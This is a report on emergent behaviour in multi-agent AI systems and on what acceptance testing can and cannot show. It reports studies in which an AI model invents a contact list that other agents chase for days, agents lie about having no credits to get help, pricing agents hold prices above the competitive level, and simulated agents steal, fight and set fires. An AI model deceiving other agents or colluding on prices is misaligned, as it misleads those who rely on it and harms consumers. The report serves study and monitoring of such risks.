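# Emergent behaviour in deployed multi-agent AI systems, and how to monitor for it in credit, healthcare and infrastructure

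## What makes the behaviour of AI agents emergent rather than designed

Emergent behaviour in a system of several AI agents is a pattern in the whole system that arises from interaction between the agents and is not in any component's specification. The idea is older than AI, and philosophers and scientists have long applied it to flocks of birds, traffic jams and computer networks. A company that runs AI agents can check every one, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still not know how they will behave together.

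Waymo's driverless taxis showed a mild case of emergent behaviour in San Francisco in 2024. The company had rented a lot beside an apartment building where its cars could wait between trips, and at night the cars honked at one another. ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) reported on 14 August that one resident, Randol White, had put up with the noise for weeks. Neighbours said the honking peaked at around four in the morning, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*. The cause was a new safety feature that makes a Waymo car honk when another car reverses toward it and comes too close. The company told CBS News that the feature worked well on city streets. No car malfunctioned in the lot, but more than two dozen Waymos with the same rule shared a small space and honked as others backed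 up toward them. Heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* described chain reactions among them. Waymo said it "didn't quite anticipate" how often the feature would fire in its own lots, and changed the software.

### Agents and systems of agents

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action, acts and observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the federal industry department, uses this loop to distinguish agents from other AI systems. By this definition, a self-driving car or a chess engine is an agent, but a language model that answers a single prompt is not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower textbook definition, in which agents also use feedback to adapt how they act. Emergence does not require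 adaptation (the Waymo cars followed a fixed rule), but agents that adapt to one another can produce a much wider range of patterns.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, through messages or through a shared environment. A folder that two agents both read and write is enough. Reid and colleagues count each running copy of a design as a separate agent because each copy has its own context. By that count, the two dozen parked taxis were a multi-agent system, even though they ran identical software and nobody had set out to build one.

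A pattern of behaviour in the whole system is designed if it was written in advance into a specification, prompt or workflow. It is emergent if it arises from interaction and does not appear in any component's specification.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau explained how a pattern can follow entirely from its parts and still surprise people who know the parts well. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) starts with a system S made of small parts, a rule D that determines how each part's state changes from one moment to the next, and the external conditions, meaning the starting state and whatever enters from outside. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if P can be derived from D and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". Simulation here means applying the rule repeatedly to see whether P occurs, because no formula can predict it without going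 through those steps.

Bedau's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some starting shapes are easy to follow, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. A five-cell shape called the R pentomino throws off debris in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to let it run. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, report that it stops growing and settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

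*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a later paper by Bedau, distinguishes weak emergence from two neighbouring ideas. A "resultant" property belongs to the whole but follows from the parts by a short derivation. For example, no single point on a circle is round, but the circle's roundness follows from all its points being the same distance from the centre. Strong emergence would give the whole causal powers that nothing about the parts could explain. Bedau finds no evidence that science needs strong emergence, and nothing known about AI agents requires it either. The paper also explains why tests of a single part mislead. Each part's next state depends on its neighbours, so its behaviour in isolation, or in a few simple settings, does not show how it will behave in all settings.

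Critics have questioned whether "only by simulation" describes the world or just the limits of what people can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* traces this dispute and defends the view that it describes the world. An operator can leave the question open, because a pattern nobody has derived causes as much trouble whether or not someone could have derived it. A bigger difficulty is that Bedau's definition may be too strict to include the honking. An engineer with the honking rule and a plan of the parking lot might have foreseen the noise after a minute's thought, which would make it resultant on Bedau's terms. The working definition above is looser and includes the honking. It also fits a suggestion by the philosopher Hovda, cited by Szabo and Teo, that emergence comes in degrees according to how much simulation is needed to derive the fact, which for the honking is very little.

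### Emergent misbehaviour in computer systems

Engineers of networks and operating systems ran into the problem well before there were language models. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, a 2006 conference paper, warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would increase as software became more complex, more interconnected and more widely spread. Mogul wanted engineers to sort such misbehaviour into kinds, as a first step toward detecting and predicting it. Four of the kinds turn up again and again:

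- Oscillation, in which the system swings between states and never settles. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a version among warehouse robots: the controller clears one jam by changing which robot waits for which, this causes a second jam, and clearing the second brings back the first.
- Unwanted synchronisation, in which components that ought to act at different times fall into step. Routers that each send updates on their own timer can end up all sending at once.
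- Deadlock, in which every process waits for something that another process holds, so that none can go on. In the related livelock, all of them stay busy and none makes progress.
- Thrashing, in which overhead eats up the work. A computer short of memory can spend most of its time moving data to disk and back, with little left over for running programs.

Emergent behaviour is not visible in any single component. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025), for example, treats deadlock and livelock as emergent properties of a program's global execution. It adds that the number of possible global states grows exponentially with the number of processes, so engineers cannot list and check them all.

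Two cases from computer networks show how parts that are reasonable on their own can combine badly. Internet routers use a rule called route flap damping, which suppresses routes that keep changing, to stop instability from spreading. Mao, Govindan and colleagues, in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, found that the rule can make the network much slower to settle on routes that are fairly stable. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a network laid out as a tree, in which a broadcast message travelled up to the root and the root sent it down every branch. Someone had disconnected a cable, and the signal bounced back from the loose end looking like a new broadcast. The nearest machine forwarded it to the root, the root sent it down again, and the message kept circulating as fast as the network could carry it. Cable reflections and broadcast handling belong to different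 layers of the system, so an engineer working on one would have had little reason to think about the other.

Not everyone accepts that such failures deserve their own name. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of reading notes for a Brown University course, objected that software has an author who usually sees the whole system, so an author who fails to predict its behaviour has built a buggy system. The computer scientist John Rushby partly agrees. In his talk slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*, he asks whether these failures are emergent "or just unexpected" and answers that they are probably just unexpected, but he still thinks it may help to treat them as different in kind. The case for doing so is practical, because engineers look for a bug in a component and fix it there. The honking had no faulty component, and Waymo had to change a rule that worked everywhere else. Gomez's objection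 also assumes that someone sees the whole system, which is often untrue once the agents belong to different owners.

### A test in three questions

An operator who notices an odd pattern in the logs can sort it with three questions.

1. Is the pattern a property of the whole system, something one would describe in terms of the market, the queue or the fleet and could not attribute to a single agent?
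2. Does any specification state it? Prompts, role descriptions and workflow diagrams count as specifications, as does code.
3. Does it vanish when one agent runs alone, or when recorded inputs take the place of its partners?

A pattern is emergent if it belongs to the group as a whole, nobody specified it, and it depends on the agents interacting. The nightly honking among Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot was emergent because it was a pattern of the whole group, Waymo had not specified it, and a car alone in the lot would have stayed silent.

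The check on isolated agents has a formal counterpart. Szabo and Teo, building on earlier work by Kubik, write the set of emergent states as

L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum

where L_whole contains every state the system can reach when its agents interact with one another and with their environment, and L_sum contains the states one gets by adding up the agents' separate behaviours with the interaction left out. Whatever remains after the subtraction needed the interaction. It is a set of candidates, and someone still has to pick out the patterns that matter. Both sets also grow so quickly with the number of agents that a full calculation is out of reach for most systems, even though Szabo and Teo found ways to shrink them. In practice an operator tries a few substitutions and looks at what disappears.

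When an agent is tested on recorded inputs, the other agents in the recording can't react to what it does. A parked Waymo given a recording of a neighbour backing up too close will honk, because its rule requires it, but the recording can't reproduce the chain reaction. The tester therefore has to look for the pattern itself and ignore the single acts that contribute to it.

### Four cases

Reid and colleagues describe an insurer whose triage agent passes every claim to an assessment agent on a fixed form, with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date and amount. The flow of claims between the agents is a property of the whole system, and it stops when either agent runs alone. But it is designed, because it is written into the workflow. The isolation check alone would have wrongly classed it as emergent, since any interaction between agents stops when they are separated.

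A wrong figure passed down a chain of agents is a borderline case, closer to an ordinary fault with a missing check than to emergence. Suppose the triage agent misreads a claim for $1,200 as $12,000, and the assessment agent approves the larger sum. Nobody specified this outcome, and the whole chain produces the overpayment. But the triage agent makes the same mistake when it runs alone on the same document, and the assessment agent approves the same wrong amount when given the recorded form. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure and trace it to an error by a single agent. They cite Barrak's study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

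One model's error becomes emergent behaviour when the agents' reactions to one another sustain it. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search arose because the agents relied on what others had left behind, and it would not have happened to o3 alone.

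Pricing agents are a clearer case. In experiments where several sellers each told an agent to earn as much as it could, prices settled well above the competitive level and stayed there. The price level is a property of the market, and no prompt mentions coordination. Retaliation can keep prices high, because undercutting is unprofitable if the other agents respond with cuts of their own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which applies Jochen Fromm's taxonomy of emergence to AI, has a class for this sort of loop, in which the parts produce the system's behaviour and that behaviour then changes the parts. Testing an agent against recorded rivals breaks the loop, because the recordings never respond to a price cut. An agent that is still learning would discover that undercutting is profitable, and the high price should fall. An agent whose behaviour has already settled might keep charging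 the high price for some time, and a tester who saw only that agent could wrongly conclude that the others had nothing to do with it.

The last case is a swarm that someone builds to produce a useful pattern, such as a group of drones that flies as a flock. Each drone reacts only to the drones near it, and the flock is a property of the whole group that disappears when a drone flies alone. The project brief specifies the flock, but the rules inside each drone do not. The flock is therefore emergent in how it comes about and designed in the sense that somebody asked for it. Testers can measure its behaviour against the brief, but only for what the brief covers. Szabo and Teo point out that researchers who engineer emergent behaviour tend not to analyse its side effects, so a flock may fly as intended in open air but do something nobody considered at a narrow gap.

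Emergent behaviour can be welcome. Szabo and Teo give the example of people adapting a software product to tasks its designer never had in mind. An operator who blocked every unplanned pattern would lose some good ones, so knowing that a pattern is emergent isn't enough to decide whether to stop it.

Emergent behaviour is easy to confuse with what researchers call the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that small models lack and larger ones have. A large model that can do arithmetic can do it with no other agent present, so this ability fails the isolation check and is not emergent in the multi-agent sense.

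### Who governs the agents

To run the isolation check, someone must be able to separate the agents and recombine them. Who can do that depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets its objectives and permissions, and controls the medium through which the agents interact. It can assemble the whole system in a sandbox, record every hand-off, replace any agent with a recording, and shut everything down. Waymo was in this position and could change the rule in all its cars. Even with full control, though, an organisation may be unable to trace a harm to one agent or step. Reid and colleagues allow for "diffuse causation", where many individually reasonable actions together cause the harm and even a complete record contains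 no decisive step.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, under rules they have all accepted. Each organisation can inspect only its own agents. A seller could test its pricing agent against recorded behaviour from rivals' agents, but to test it with the real ones it would need the rivals' cooperation or a marketplace operator with the power to require it. The participants also have different incentives, and some may not want any scrutiny.

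In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on public infrastructure with no central authority. An operator can record what reached its own agent and how the agent responded, but it cannot re-run the counterparties. Reid and colleagues expect failures here to appear at the scale of whole populations of agents, which no participant can observe.

An organisation chooses its setting when it decides where to deploy agents, but it can misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail, among others, and as of mid-2026 had not seen any that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. The firms' agents were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Customers had also begun to send their own agents. A company may govern every agent it has deployed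 on a service desk built for human callers, but once a customer's agent opens a conversation there, the system includes an ungoverned agent.

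## What has happened when AI agents were run together

In spring 2026, the company Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten AI agents. The agents could move between more than 40 places, talk, publish and vote. They had over 120 tools, including ones for punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave every town the same ten roles, starting resources and rules. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Only the language models differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

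The agents' energy ran down constantly, recharging it cost credits, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. The agents got credits mainly from grants they awarded one another by vote. With 70% approval, they could also pass laws or remove a member.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution |
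| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | Fighting began within hours, and every agent was dead in about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683, still rising | The agents talked a great deal, often about things with no basis in the simulated world, and kept destroying property |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | The agents cast no votes, neglected to keep themselves alive and were dead within seven days |
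| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | The agents voted more than in any other world and disagreed more |

The crime counts come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's post about the study. The paper defines a crime as a punch, theft or act of arson that succeeded.

That definition leaves out lying, and the peaceful Claude world had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent told another that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when it still had some. The mixed world had seven such cases. The 18 cases came from a handful of episodes, because the same plea sent to five agents counted five times.

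Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the general outcome was the same across runs. It published figures from only one run per world, so outside readers can't tell how much a number like 683 would vary between runs. Some of the figures also conflict. The post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while a table in the paper adds up to 237. The same table lists 28 fires set by an agent called Flora, but a later passage gives 56.

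The authors all work for Emergence AI, which builds agents and used its own agent software for the study. The company's post ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures, which the experiment did not test. It has released its prompts and logs, so others can check the counts. It chose cheaper models to save money, and the vendors' flagship models might behave differently.

### The first week

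The worlds diverged early. Akkil and colleagues used an automatic classifier to check every action for crimes. On the first day it flagged 51 actions in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world, five in the mixed world and none in the other two. The classifier overcounted, because it included failed attempts and mere mentions of a crime, but the differences between worlds were large. Akkil and colleagues say each world's outcome was essentially fixed by the end of the first week, and they suggest that operators might be able to forecast a long run from a short early window.

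They did not test such a forecast. Two of the five worlds also died out within that first week, so their first-week data already included the outcome. The Gemini and mixed worlds are better evidence. By the seventh day the classifier had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world, and by the end it had flagged 1,018 and 600. The Gemini world was the more violent of the two at both points, but that is a single comparison between two runs.

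Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues say the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

### The same models in mixed company

Some agents behaved differently when they shared a world with agents running on other models. In the Grok-only world, 4.6% of the agents' actions were violations, compared with 0.4% for the three Grok agents in the mixed world. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose slightly, from 0.4% to 0.5%. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, or three violations in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

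One agent, Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' violations. Its role was to take risks that others avoided, but it had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude-only world. In the mixed world, Flora, which ran on Gemini, burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. It committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. Because all three acts were against the agent that had burned down Kade's home, they look more like retaliation than a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers, which is how the company's post presents them.

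The fall in Grok's rate is much larger, but differences in role could also explain it. The Grok-only figure averages over all ten roles, while in the mixed world Grok filled only three, and some roles called for more confrontation than others. Akkil and colleagues point out that in Kade's role, Grok committed violations at a rate of 3.6% and Claude at 0.07%. This is good evidence that the model matters, but it does not separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the roles. Individual agents also differed a lot. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's table, and the third committed three. A cleaner test would keep one agent's model and role fixed, change only its neighbours, and repeat the run many times.

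### The contact list

Agents can mislead one another without any hostility. Four agents in the AI Village were working together to gather 100 people in person to celebrate a story the agents had written. They spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, each agent had its own computer and memory and ran for about two hours a day, so the four days amounted to roughly eight hours of running time.

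o3 had already made up a budget and a phone. AI Digest explains that the other agents tended to take such claims at face value and write them into their memories as facts. When the search for the list failed, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox, and ended up with a list of the other agents and the project's helpdesk. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed, and 23 people came to the event.

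Other information did not spread. Gemini emailed the whole team a picture for the event, and every other agent ignored it. AI Digest does not know why some claims enter the group's shared memory and others don't. The episode with the list is also a single case, and nobody has rerun it without o3 or without the empty file that seemed to confirm the story.

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes a small simulation in which agents moved around a field and sent one another messages. At the fourth step, one agent mentioned a cave that did not exist. Inventions like this became shared beliefs within clusters of agents.

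### Conventions and collective bias

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence, because researchers can repeat them and test the agents separately. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how a group settles on a shared name for something. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from 24 copies of one language model. Each agent in the pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

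With all four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. This happened by the fifteenth round with three of the models and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from 50%. By an agent's third round the figure was 56.3%, and the population then tended to settle on M.

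The cause was how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed to match switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. But after two failures, agents favoured M. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M in 84.8% of trials, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45.1%. Such differences accumulated as agents met others that already leaned toward M.

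Testers could not have found this bias by testing single agents with empty memories. They would have found the uneven reactions by giving single agents a range of made-up histories, but they would still have had to work out how those reactions combine in a group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a settled convention. They added agents that always played the other letter and checked whether the rest switched. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. The threshold also depended on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

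Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that this was emergence. They argued that the simulation's rules push agents to repeat a letter that has just matched, which makes agreement trivial. They also suspected that the models' training data covered such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they showed the set-up to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

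Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every model answered one opponent. An agent that believed this and kept its first successful letter would hinder agreement across the group, because different pairs start with different letters. Knowing the game also does not let an agent work out which letter should win, and it cannot explain why a few agents that never switch letters can overturn a settled choice.

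The reply is convincing on the bias and the tipping points, but less convincing on agreement itself, which the models' training may well have helped. This matters less to someone running agents than to a social scientist, because a group that converges out of habit learned in training has still converged. The larger limit is that these agents were identical, paired at random and choosing meaningless letters, while agents at work have different models, fixed partners and choices that matter.

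### Pricing agents

Pricing experiments are closer to real use, and in them the pattern costs somebody money. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms an agent. In every period, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own sales. The agents had instructions, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. These did not suggest cooperating with or punishing a rival, or reveal that the rival was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

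Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price in a single round. Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but profits under the first prompt came close to what a monopolist would earn.

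Agents given the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. The main result held in a 2026 update with GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

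Other set-ups give different results. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer, so that competition should push the price down almost to cost. They compared two ways of deploying a language model:

- In the first, the agent set a price every period after seeing the raw record of both sellers' prices in recent periods. Two such agents could keep prices high.
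- In the second, the agent stepped in only every 25 periods. It saw a summary of past results and gave a set of probabilities from which the software drew each price. Two of these agents moved toward the competitive level.

The comparison shows that knowing the model and the prompt is not enough to predict the price. The two deployments differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference matters most. In mixed markets, one agent held its price high, the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers, and the first occasionally cut its price to win some back. Both could keep their prices above cost without ever settling on a stable price.

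Conventional learning algorithms can do this too. Bichler and colleagues played seven of them against one another in pairs. Most pairs ended with prices near cost, but two copies of an algorithm called UCB kept prices close to the highest allowed. Agents can also coordinate on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents decided how much of several products to supply, and divided the markets between them.

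All of these experiments used simulated markets, usually with two sellers. Fish and colleagues note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but the experiments do not measure how those tools affect fares.

### Which results are emergent

Researchers call most of these findings "emergent", but some meet the criteria better than others. There are three criteria: the pattern belongs to the whole system, no specification states it, and it disappears when the agents don't interact.

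| Result | Belongs to the whole system? | Unspecified? | Needs interaction? | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day search for the contact list | Yes | Yes | Very likely, but nobody has rerun it | Yes |
| A population agreeing on one letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Populations favouring M over Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High prices between two agents | Yes | Yes, though the wording affects how high | Yes | Yes |
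| Fighting in the Grok world | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Kade's three violations | No, one agent committed them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deaths in the GPT-5-mini world | Probably not | Yes | Untested | Probably not |
| 98% approval in the Claude world | Yes | Yes | Untested | Unclear |

In the letter experiments, every population settled on A when agents could choose from the whole alphabet. This result clearly does not count as emergent, because single agents with empty memories already preferred A by a wide margin, and anyone testing one agent could have predicted it.

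The prompts make the fighting in the Grok world harder to classify. Each agent's prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore a need called Influence, but also described physical violence as criminal. One agent's role was to take what it could and "weaponize" information. Another, labelled conflict mediator, was to create conflict and could use "physical confrontations" to do so. Some fighting is unsurprising under such instructions, but they didn't make it certain, since the Claude agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes. Once fighting began, the agents' reactions to one another kept it going. On the first day an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and then robbed it, and Anchor threatened Flora in return.

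The ten agents that died in the GPT-5-mini world each seem to have failed individually, and in the same way. They did not do what they needed to survive, and there is no sign that they stopped one another from doing it. However, the grants depended on other agents' votes, so the lack of any voting may have made matters worse.

The constitution in the Claude world made taking part a duty, which explains the number of votes. It does not explain the 98% approval, because agents were instructed to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything. The agents may have been conforming to one another, or each may have been inclined to approve whatever it read. Giving the same 58 proposals to a single Claude agent that could not see the others' votes or comments would help distinguish between these explanations.

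## What acceptance testing can and cannot show

Acceptance testing is the set of tests a system must pass before release. Testers run the system on prepared cases and compare what it does with written requirements. When testing an agent, they also check which tools it called, what it wrote to shared files and whether it stopped on command.

One reproducible failure in acceptance testing proves that the system can fail in that way, and a clean result limits how common a failure can be. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, wrote *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* in response to critics who think safety tests are close to worthless. Kaur calculated that a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent runs, so a few hundred clean runs are strong evidence against common failures.

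That evidence applies to one version of a system, under the test's conditions, on cases like the ones tested. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call evaluation before release valuable but note that most of it takes place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use. With many agents, the gap between test and use has several separate causes, some easier to address than others.

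### Kinds of validity

A test result supports a claim about the live system only if a sound argument connects the two. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that this argument is the weak point in testing agents. A developer can run every required test, report the results accurately and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour after deployment.

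An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), lists five kinds of validity that help to find the weak point. The list comes from Salaudeen and colleagues. The examples below use a hypothetical insurer testing its claims agents.

| Kind of validity | Question | How the insurer's test could lack it |
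|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Every test claim has complete paperwork |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict real outcomes or match a trusted standard? | Agents with high test scores make as many mistakes on real claims as agents with low ones |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Testers count how often the agents agree and treat that as accuracy |
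| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | The agents coordinate well in a simulated office but not on the company's live systems |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on the result and it is wrong? | Managers cut human review because the agents passed |

Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety test sets with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. That is a problem of external validity, and adding more prompts of the same sort would not fix it. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts may still be close to what real attackers write.

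### Safe agents can make an unsafe system

Two agents that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose one agent can read customers' medical records but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point using three capabilities, where having the first two together unlocks a forbidden third. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This shows how common such combinations are, though most will be harmless. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations.

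Errors that spread are a different way for safe parts to make an unsafe whole. Suppose k agents read each agent's output, and each reader repeats an error with probability 0.2. One agent with the error then passes it to an average of

R = 0.2k

others. If k = 3, then R = 0.6. The first agent passes the error to 0.6 others on average, they pass it to 0.36 more, and so on. The total, counting the first agent, is

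1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 2.5

agents. If k = 6, then R = 1.2, and each round has more carriers on average than the last. Such an error dies out by chance about 63% of the time and otherwise spreads without limit. No agent has changed between the two cases. A test of a single agent would find the same 0.2 in both.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Readers repeat the error independently of one another. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice an error may take in all the readers or none.
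- Every reader is meeting the error for the first time. A real system has a limited number of agents, and the spread stops when it runs out of new ones.
- Nobody corrects an agent that has accepted the error.
- The probability stays at 0.2 when the number of readers rises.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, analyse a fuller model in which agents can also reject or correct a false claim. The threshold is still R = 1, but corrections lower R. They also planted false claims among six copies of the model grok-4.3. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the claim when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. The share that accepted it stayed at one third, so the extra spread came entirely from the extra links. This test checks the arithmetic more than it measures how gullible agents are, because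 each message displayed a reliability score and the agents followed the higher score.

Adding links does not raise R if a sender has a fixed budget of messages or attention to divide among its readers. Each link then gets weaker as the number of links grows, and Niu and colleagues show that R stays the same however dense the network is. Links can also improve accuracy. In one of their calculations, agents that are each right 65% of the time need 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time when they check their answers by majority vote. An operator who cuts links to contain errors may therefore lose accuracy.

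R is also hard to know before release. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that shared causes of failure, repeated contacts and limits on what agents may do can all shift the threshold, and advises operators to estimate R for their own deployment. The layout of the network matters as well as the number of links. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly reached most of a network if it was densely connected or ran through a hub, and built up more slowly when communication was decentralised.

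The main objection is that good measurements of individual agents can predict how the whole system behaves. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) fed errors to agents in six kinds of workflow, measured how each agent's output changed, and combined these responses according to the workflow's layout to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predicted ranking of conditions by how strongly errors spread had a correlation of about 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the layout. Their predictions of the size of the effect improved much less on the simpler method, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. They also measured agents working inside known workflows, so their method suits an operator who controls every agent and has a correct diagram of the connections.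 It does not make testing agents in isolation sufficient.

A stronger objection comes from formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system cannot break a rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. But if agent 2 is committed to choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. The paper's software checks a set of such commitments together, then blocks any action that would break one. Safe parts do make a safe whole here, because the proof covers how the parts interact. The proof requires a finite model of the environment that is exact for the safety rule in question. Engineers may be able to build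 one for robots on a grid, but nobody has one for language models that exchange free text with customers.

### Rare failures

A system can pass every test run and still have failures too rare to have appeared. If it fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.

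A failure rate at that limit can still produce many failures if the system is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of uses. After 3,000 clean runs, a system that handles 50,000 cases a day could still average up to 50 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. If the agents share a weakness, an average of 50 a day could also mean weeks without failures and then thousands at once.

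Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The same questions apply to agents. If testers check only the final answer, they learn little from 3,000 clean runs about what the agents wrote into a shared file during those runs.

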